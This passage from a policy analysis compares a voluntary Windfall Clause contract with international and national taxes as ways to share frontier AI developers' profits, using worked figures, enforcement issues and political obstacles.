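But the location of those few firms' headquarters matters more. Suppose four developers each earn $37.5 billion of profit that a treaty would reallocate to market countries. Each of four home countries has 20% of every firm's customers, and the rest of the world has the remaining 20%. For simplicity, each firm records all its profit at home.

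If the four developers are each in a different country, each home country gives up the right to tax $37.5 billion of profit and gains the right to tax 20% of the $150 billion total, or $30 billion. It might well accept the net loss of $7.5 billion in taxable profit to avoid tariffs and double taxation. If all four developers are in one country, that country gives up $150 billion and gets back $30 billion. Its net loss is $120 billion, 16 times as large, while every other country gains.

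The second case is closer to today's market, in which three of the four leading developers are American. The United States would lose the most under a treaty, and it can defeat one by refusing to join. If one American firm came to dominate AI, the tax would be easiest to administer, but the United States would also have the strongest reasons to block it. An agreement would be more likely if Europe or Asia had more successful developers, though Chinese developers might give China a similar reason to object.

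The veto only covers some taxes, however. The United States could stop Pillar One by doing nothing, but it had to bargain for its exemption from Pillar Two, and low-tax countries can still tax American groups. Taxes that each country can adopt alone therefore have better prospects, provided the country can withstand retaliation. The United States might also come to support minimum taxes in other countries if AI cut into its revenue from taxes on labour, because such taxes would leave its own developers fewer places to shift their profits.

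### Collecting from a foreign firm

A state has stronger powers than any private distributor. It can compel a firm to hand over records, and many tax authorities can issue a bill that stands unless the firm appeals, whereas a distributor has to win in court or arbitration before it can collect anything. But most of a state's powers depend on the firm having people or property in the country.

| Power | Firm with a large local business | Firm that sells only from abroad |
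|---|---|---|
| Audit | Can demand records and question staff | Needs help from the home country |
| Penalties and interest | Can add them to the bill and collect them | Adds to a debt that the firm may ignore |
| Seizure | Can take bank accounts, data centres and other property | Can take mainly what local customers owe |
| Deduction by customers | Can require businesses to hold back tax when they pay | The same, but harder with consumers |
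| Exclusion from the market | Costs the firm its customers and its investment | Costs the firm its customers |

A market country cannot easily collect unpaid tax abroad. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' tax claims. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed Canada's lawsuit accusing a tobacco company of helping smugglers avoid Canadian cigarette taxes. Many governments have agreed to collect taxes for one another, but the United States does this for only a few treaty partners. A windfall agreement has an advantage here because most countries' courts have to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

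The easiest way around this problem is to collect the tax before the money leaves the country. If a local bank pays a developer $100 million a year, the government can require the bank to withhold 5% for the tax authority. This works for the large business customers that provide most of the developers' revenue. Millions of consumers paying by card are much harder to cover, though a government could require card companies to deduct the tax.

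Many foreign companies also pay tax without being forced. Online sellers routinely register for VAT in countries where they have no office because they want to keep selling there. A developer would probably pay a modest tax on its sales for the same reason, especially if its rivals paid it too.

Taxes on profit lead to much longer disputes, even in countries where the firm does a lot of business. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple, after finding that Ireland had given it illegal tax benefits. The US government objected, and Ireland appealed. Apple put the money in escrow in 2018, but the EU's highest court did not settle the case until 2024. Europe won because its courts had jurisdiction over Apple's Irish companies and the money was already there. A developer that ran everything from California would be far harder to pursue.

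Home countries struggle with such cases too. In 2023, the US tax authority told Microsoft that it owed another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how the company had divided its profit between countries. Microsoft disputed the bill. Auditors of a frontier developer would have similar trouble valuing its models, and the developer could afford better experts than most governments.

A country's threat to exclude a developer from its market works without help from the developer's home government, but that government can retaliate with tariffs, as it can against the tax itself. As with a windfall agreement, the threat is believable only if local customers can switch to a similar model. If one developer were far ahead, excluding it could harm the country more than losing the tax revenue would.

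## Choosing between the routes, or combining them

A contract and a tax can both fail against a powerful firm whose home government takes its side. The choice between them depends on how much money each would raise, who would get it and how likely it is to be collected.

### Both routes applied to the same firm

Suppose one developer has yearly revenue of $6 trillion and profit of $3 trillion in a world economy of $150 trillion. Its profit is 2% of gross world product, and it pays 15% tax on all of that profit. Under the sample windfall function, it owes about $313 billion a year, nearly all of it from the 20% bracket.

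Pillar One would let market countries tax $600 billion of the firm's profit. At a 20% rate they would collect $120 billion, but the countries that now tax this profit at 15% would give up $90 billion. Governments as a whole would gain only $30 billion. Windfall Trust writes that giving market countries a larger share would not affect the total tax collected, which is true only if every country taxes the profit at the same rate.

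Raising the firm's tax rate from 15% to 25% would bring in $300 billion in new revenue. If governments adopted this rate and Pillar One together, the total gain would still be $300 billion, because the extra tax in market countries would count towards the 25%.

The Clause payment is also new money, unless the firm can deduct it from its taxable income. If its home country allowed deductions of up to 10% of income, the firm would deduct $300 billion and save $45 billion in tax. The net gain to everyone outside the firm would then be about $268 billion.

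If the same business were divided among four equal firms, each would have a profit of $750 billion. None would reach the 20% bracket, so each would owe $6 billion under the Clause. The tax figures would stay the same because they depend on profit margins and tax rates.

| Measure | One firm | Four equal firms | New money with one firm | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | $313 billion | $24 billion | $268 billion to $313 billion | Anyone the distributor chooses |
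| Pillar One | $120 billion | $120 billion | $30 billion | Market countries |
| Tax rate raised from 15% to 25% | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion | Mainly low-tax countries and the home country |

These totals don't show the large differences between countries. The next table compares a poor country, which has 2% of the world's people and 0.2% of the developers' sales, with a rich one that has 1% of the people and 3% of the sales. It assumes that the distributor pays everyone in the world the same amount and that the developers record no profit in either country.

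| Measure | Populous poor country | Rich market country |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, one firm | $6.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Windfall Clause, four firms | $480 million | $240 million |
| Pillar One | $240 million | $3.6 billion |
| Tax rate raised to 25% | $0 | $0 |

The poor country does better under the Clause even in the four-firm case, where the Clause raises only a fifth of what market countries would collect under Pillar One. The rich country does better under Pillar One in both cases. Governments that all want a share of AI profits may therefore disagree about which route to take.

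A distributor could do more for the poor country by not paying everyone equally. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found several health programmes, including deworming and malaria prevention, more cost-effective than cash grants. They add that the distributor could give the money to a government if the government could spend it better than a charity.

### How the routes compare by criterion

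| Criterion | Windfall agreement | Multilateral tax |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A board can sign within months, though no frontier developer has | Years of negotiation, then national laws or ratification |
| Coverage | Signatories and the companies they control | All large firms, unless their home country wins an exemption |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits, and arbitration awards that most countries recognise | Audits, penalties and seizure, but mostly where the firm has people or property |
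| Reach across borders | Any country | Countries with sales, recorded profit or a headquarters |
| Legitimacy | Depends on who runs the distributor | Stronger, at least where voters can remove the government |
| Ease of reversal | The parties can change it privately | Legislatures can repeal it publicly |

Contracts have so far not been faster than tax reform, though they ought to be. Pillar Two took about three years to go from an outline to law in dozens of countries. The Windfall Clause is older, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have signed it.

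Tax reform can also happen suddenly. Windfall Trust describes its progressive tax as a long-term strategy, not a plan for 2026, but notes that upheavals make new policies possible, citing the Bretton Woods monetary system after the Second World War and governments' direct payments to citizens during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mass unemployment caused by AI could have a similar effect. A firm is most likely to sign a contract long before its windfall, whereas voters may demand a tax only once they can see the profits. This is a good reason to pursue a contract first without giving up on a tax.

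Because of the contract's weaker coverage, one firm's refusal can reduce the total by more than that firm's own share. Suppose the four firms agree to apply the Clause's thresholds to their combined profits, and together owe $313 billion. If one firm with a quarter of the profits refuses, and the contract counts only signatories' profits, the other three owe about $163 billion, so the total falls by almost half. With a flat charge of 10% of profits, the same refusal would reduce the total only from $300 billion to $225 billion.

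A tax also has more legitimacy, because the governments that collect it can regulate the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the Clause would share the profits of advanced AI but leave control of it in private hands. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats a share of AI profits and a say in how AI is governed as separate goals. A contract that only provides money would do little for someone who mainly fears the power of a dominant developer.

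Mistakes are easier to correct in a tax than in a contract. If a tax rate turned out to be too high, legislatures could lower it, and voters would know. A badly drafted windfall function lasts until both parties agree to change it, and a firm that benefits from the mistake has little reason to agree. But a tax is also more vulnerable to foreign pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax within two days of an American threat, whereas a private distributor has no exports for the United States to put tariffs on.

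### Whether a contract avoids politics

O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2019 that the Clause "depends only on convincing individual firms, not political majorities". This is true of getting it signed, but a firm's home government can later tax the same profits, limit what the firm charges, refuse a deduction for the payments or forbid them.

The US government can also demand a share for itself. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pointed to the government's 10% stake in Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion, and to the cut it takes from some Nvidia chip sales. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a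 stake in the company. Trump's answer did not amount to a policy, but he got the Intel stake without a new law.

The temptation to interfere would grow with the payments. If the firm in the example were American and the distributor paid everyone in the world equally, about $300 billion of the $313 billion would go abroad each year. A candidate could promise to keep that money at home. Giving the home country a larger share, as in the split agreement, would make such a promise less attractive.

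On the other hand, the obstacles that make a tax treaty hard to ratify would also protect a contract. Opponents would have to pass a law to ban the payments, and a minority in the Senate can block most laws. A contract can therefore survive without majority support as long as no determined majority opposes it, whereas a tax treaty needs support from two thirds of the Senate. This advantage is smaller than the 2019 paper suggests, because a president could still pressure the firm through permits, government purchases and export rules.

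The home government might support the payments. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, explain that leading AI states may share benefits to strengthen partnerships, expand their companies' markets or win support for international safety standards. They also warn that a powerful state could use these benefits to pressure weaker ones. A government with such aims would prefer payments it could direct or withhold. The distributor's independence would protect recipients from this pressure, but would also give the home government less reason to defend the contract.

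Seger and colleagues call the Clause a "middle-ground approach" between philanthropy and state taxation. It is also a middle ground politically, because a firm can sign without any government's permission but cannot keep paying hundreds of billions of dollars a year if its own government is determined to stop it.

### Which route does better in four kinds of market

The table applies the sample function and the higher tax rate to four markets. Total profit is $3 trillion in all of them except the one with many competitors, where competition reduces it to $333 billion.

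| Market | Windfall Clause, if every developer signs | Tax rate raised from 15% to 25% | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | $313 billion | $300 billion | Contract, if the firm signs before it dominates |
| Four equal rivals | $24 billion | $300 billion | Contract with different terms now, tax if states can agree |
| Many competitors | $0 | $33 billion | Tax, mainly on sales |
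| Rents held by a chipmaker | $4 billion | $300 billion | Tax, unless the chipmaker signs |

With one dominant developer, the two routes raise nearly the same amount, so the choice depends on which is more likely to work. Let q be the chance that the firm signs and pays, and p the chance that governments adopt the higher rate and collect it from this firm. The contract raises more on average if

313q > 300p,

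or roughly whenever q is greater than p. At present p looks very low for an American firm, because the United States has won an exemption from Pillar Two's main cross-border charges. But q would also be low if the distributor waited until the firm dominated the market.

Antitrust law might not change this market. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law does not forbid a monopoly gained without anticompetitive conduct. If AI is a natural monopoly, the government might have no grounds to break up the winner. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the Clause most useful in that case.

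With four equal rivals, the sample function is a poor choice. Even if all four were certain to sign and pay, the higher tax rate would raise more on average as long as its chance of success was above 8%. This problem is specific to the sample function, since a threshold on combined profits or a flat percentage would bring the contract back to about $300 billion. A better contract is probably also more likely than a 25% minimum tax to raise money from American developers in the next few years, because they are exempt from Pillar Two's main charges.

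Neither route would raise much in a market with many competitors. Thirty firms with a profit of $100 billion each would owe nothing under the Clause, because none would pass the first threshold of $150 billion. Competition would probably also reduce their profits. If their costs stayed at $3 trillion but prices fell until profit was a tenth of revenue, revenue would drop to $3.33 trillion and profit to $333 billion. Pillar One would then reallocate nothing, and the higher tax rate would raise only $33 billion.

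Customers would save $2.67 trillion a year in this market, so a government wanting to share the gains could do more with an ordinary sales tax. Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the gains widely and quickly, but they note that people in countries with few computers and poor internet access may gain much less. Windfall agreements and profit taxes would do little for them in this market, because both depend on large profits.

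In the chipmaker row, one chipmaker earns $2 trillion and four developers earn $250 billion each. If only the developers sign, they owe $1 billion each, or $4 billion in total. If the chipmaker signs too, the total rises to about $118 billion. The higher tax rate would raise $300 billion without any company having to sign, but most of it would go to the chipmaker's home country and any low-tax countries where it records profit. Pillar One would favour countries with data centres. Countries in none of these groups therefore have a strong interest in getting the chipmaker to sign.

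### A contract that gives way to a tax

Firms will ask what happens if they sign a contract and governments then tax the same profits. The contract could lapse once governments adopt an adequate tax, but this would give signatories a reason to lobby for a weak tax. If the contract ended when states adopted Pillar One, the firm in the example would save $313 billion and pay only $30 billion more in tax. It would therefore have a strong incentive to support Pillar One and oppose any higher tax.

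The contract would avoid this if it reduced the firm's payment by one dollar for each dollar of extra tax the firm paid. The firm would pay $30 billion more in tax and $283 billion to the distributor, so its total bill would stay at $313 billion. Market countries would still collect $120 billion, because the countries that had been taxing the profit would bear the other $90 billion. The firm would also lose its financial reason to fight the tax, which might be the contract's most useful effect on tax reform.

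The reduction should cover only taxes that help the same people. If the home country alone raised its tax by $300 billion and kept the money, a full reduction would leave the distributor with $13 billion.

The 2019 paper suggests a different form of relief, a contractual limit on a firm's combined burden from the Clause and taxes. If the limit were 40% of profit and the firm's tax rate rose to 35%, its Clause payment would fall from $313 billion to $150 billion. The limit would reassure investors, but it would also let the home government take the distributor's share. The government could reduce the payment to nothing by raising its tax to 40%, at no further cost to the firm.

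### Tax credits for payments

A government could also encourage firms to sign by giving them a tax credit for what they pay. A credit is worth much more than a deduction because it reduces the tax bill itself. With a full credit, the firm would subtract its $313 billion payment from its $450 billion tax bill, leaving governments with $137 billion. The payment would cost the firm nothing, so it would readily sign. Taxpayers would fund the whole payment, since all the money the distributor received would come from lost tax revenue.

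A narrower credit makes more sense in a market country. Suppose the rich country in the earlier table has a 3% digital services tax that covers AI. The developer's sales there are $180 billion, so it owes $5.4 billion. The country could subtract what the distributor pays its residents, $3.1 billion under an equal split, and collect the remaining $2.3 billion. The firm would have a reason to sign the contract, and the country's residents would get the same total. The United States might still object to the tax, but less of it would be collected.

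### Signing as a condition of a licence

A legislature could require every developer to sign a windfall agreement before it sells advanced AI in the country. This would solve two of the main problems with voluntary contracts. No firm that wanted to sell there could gain investors by refusing to sign. The firms would also have a better answer to an antitrust claim, since the law would require each of them to sign.

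However, the law would need a political majority, and avoiding that need is the main attraction of the contract route. Trump opposes AI regulation and told interviewers that it could put companies out of business, so a federal licence of this kind is unlikely while he is president. Firms would also get less goodwill for a promise the law forced them to make.

A legislature could make a profit-sharing contract a condition of a developer's licence, or it could tax the firm instead. The licence condition is better if the aim is to help people abroad, because the contract can cover worldwide profits and name a global distributor. The distributor could also enforce an arbitration award in countries that would not enforce a foreign tax bill. But a court might treat the condition as a tax in disguise, and a firm might claim that it had signed under duress. The statute should therefore set out the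 payment terms itself, along with what the firm gets in return. It should also keep the contract in force after the licence ends, or a firm could avoid paying by giving up its licence just before a windfall.

### Market countries bargaining together

Market countries could use access to their customers to negotiate a contract without waiting for the developer's home government to ratify a treaty. A country that provides 3% of the example firm's profit can threaten to cost the firm only $90 billion a year, which is too little to obtain a worldwide payment of $313 billion. A bloc that provides a third of the profit can threaten to cost it $1 trillion a year, so the firm would lose far more by leaving than by paying, unless it expected other countries to make the same demand or thought the threat was a bluff.

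The bloc would have to stay united. A developer could offer one member cheap services or a new data centre in return for a separate deal, and each departure would weaken the rest. Members would also disagree about how to divide the money, because rich countries would prefer shares based on sales and populous poor countries would prefer equal payments per person. The members should settle the division before they approach the developer, and agree to refuse separate offers.

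This combination looks the most promising of the four. The countries' markets give them bargaining power that a charity lacks, and the contract gives them a claim that courts in most countries would enforce. The United States could still impose tariffs in response, so the bloc would need at least one member large enough to retaliate. The bloc would also need another source of AI to make its threat believable.

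### Whether a voluntary deal would weaken demand for a tax

A firm that shares some of its profits may persuade the public that a tax is unnecessary. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a related worry, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly elsewhere. They accept that a signatory might use the Clause as political cover, but think this should not prevent a worthwhile agreement.

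There is some evidence that voluntary measures reduce demand for regulation. In *Does private regulation preempt public regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments in which they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that firms had joined. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that firms may do more than the law requires in order to signal that they are already solving the problem.

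This condition is awkward for windfall agreements, because a contract that takes effect only when all rivals have signed would create the industry-wide participation that reduced support for regulation in the experiments. If one developer dominates, that developer's signature alone would be enough.

The experiments concerned pollution, and people may think differently about a tax that would raise money for them. They also measured what people wanted rather than what legislatures did. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe the research on voluntary corporate efforts and public support for regulation as small but growing. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out the rival hypothesis that support for a law increases, rather than falls, after companies adopt the practice it would require.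 A working windfall agreement might, for example, convince voters that a developer can share its profits and still prosper.

A firm's early promise to share its profits may do the most harm to a government that negotiates with the firm. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, by Fleckinger and Glachant, models a firm that improves its behaviour to pre-empt future policy. This self-regulation makes society better off if the regulator can only impose mandatory rules, but worse off if the regulator chooses a voluntary agreement. With a windfall, an early promise could weaken the government's bargaining power. A firm facing a 50% chance of a $300 billion levy should be willing to pay up to $150 billion under an agreement. If it first promised $24 billion and this reduced the chance of the levy to 20%, it would agree to no more than $60 billion.

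Whether the public loses overall depends on how likely the tax was to begin with. Let T be what the tax would raise, V the contract payment, and p and p′ the chance of the tax without and with the contract. If the firm can subtract the payment from any later tax, the public can expect

- without the contract, pT;
- with the contract, V + p′(T − V).

For the four firms, T is $300 billion and V is $24 billion. If the tax had a 20% chance of being adopted, the public could expect $60 billion without a contract. The contract would leave people worse off if it reduced that chance below about 13%. But if the tax had less than an 8% chance, the contract would raise more on average even if it made the tax impossible. These figures assume that the firms pay what they owe and that a dollar is equally valuable whoever receives it.

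O'Keefe and colleagues hope that the Clause would set a minimum and encourage further measures, including taxes. They suggest that organisations it funded could counter a monopolist's lobbying, and the payments would leave the monopolist and its owners with less money for politics. But they note that citizens who shared in a monopoly's profits would have to weigh the benefits of regulating it against a smaller windfall. People who receive a yearly payment might come to defend the company that funds it.

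The contract can provide a minimum only if it leaves governments free to do more. It should say that signing gives the firm no protection from later taxes or regulation, and governments should refuse to promise any. Publicity for small payments should also be modest. A firm that promised $6 billion a year from a $750 billion profit would be sharing less than 1%, and voters should know that before they decide whether a tax is still necessary.

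### Questions for judging a proposed deal

- What share of expected AI rents would the signatories earn, and how much would remain if the largest firm refused?
- What would they owe at today's profits, after a windfall, and if several firms divided the same windfall?
- How much of the money is new, after subtracting tax deductions, credits and payments that the firms would have made anyway?
- Who receives it, and do people outside the home country have a claim that they can enforce?
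- Who can sue if a firm doesn't pay, with what money, and in which courts?
- Who can reduce the payments, and can the recipients stop them?
- What could the home government gain by blocking or redirecting the money?
- Has anyone promised the firms lower taxes or lighter regulation in return?
- If governments later tax the same profits, which taxes reduce the payments, and by how much?
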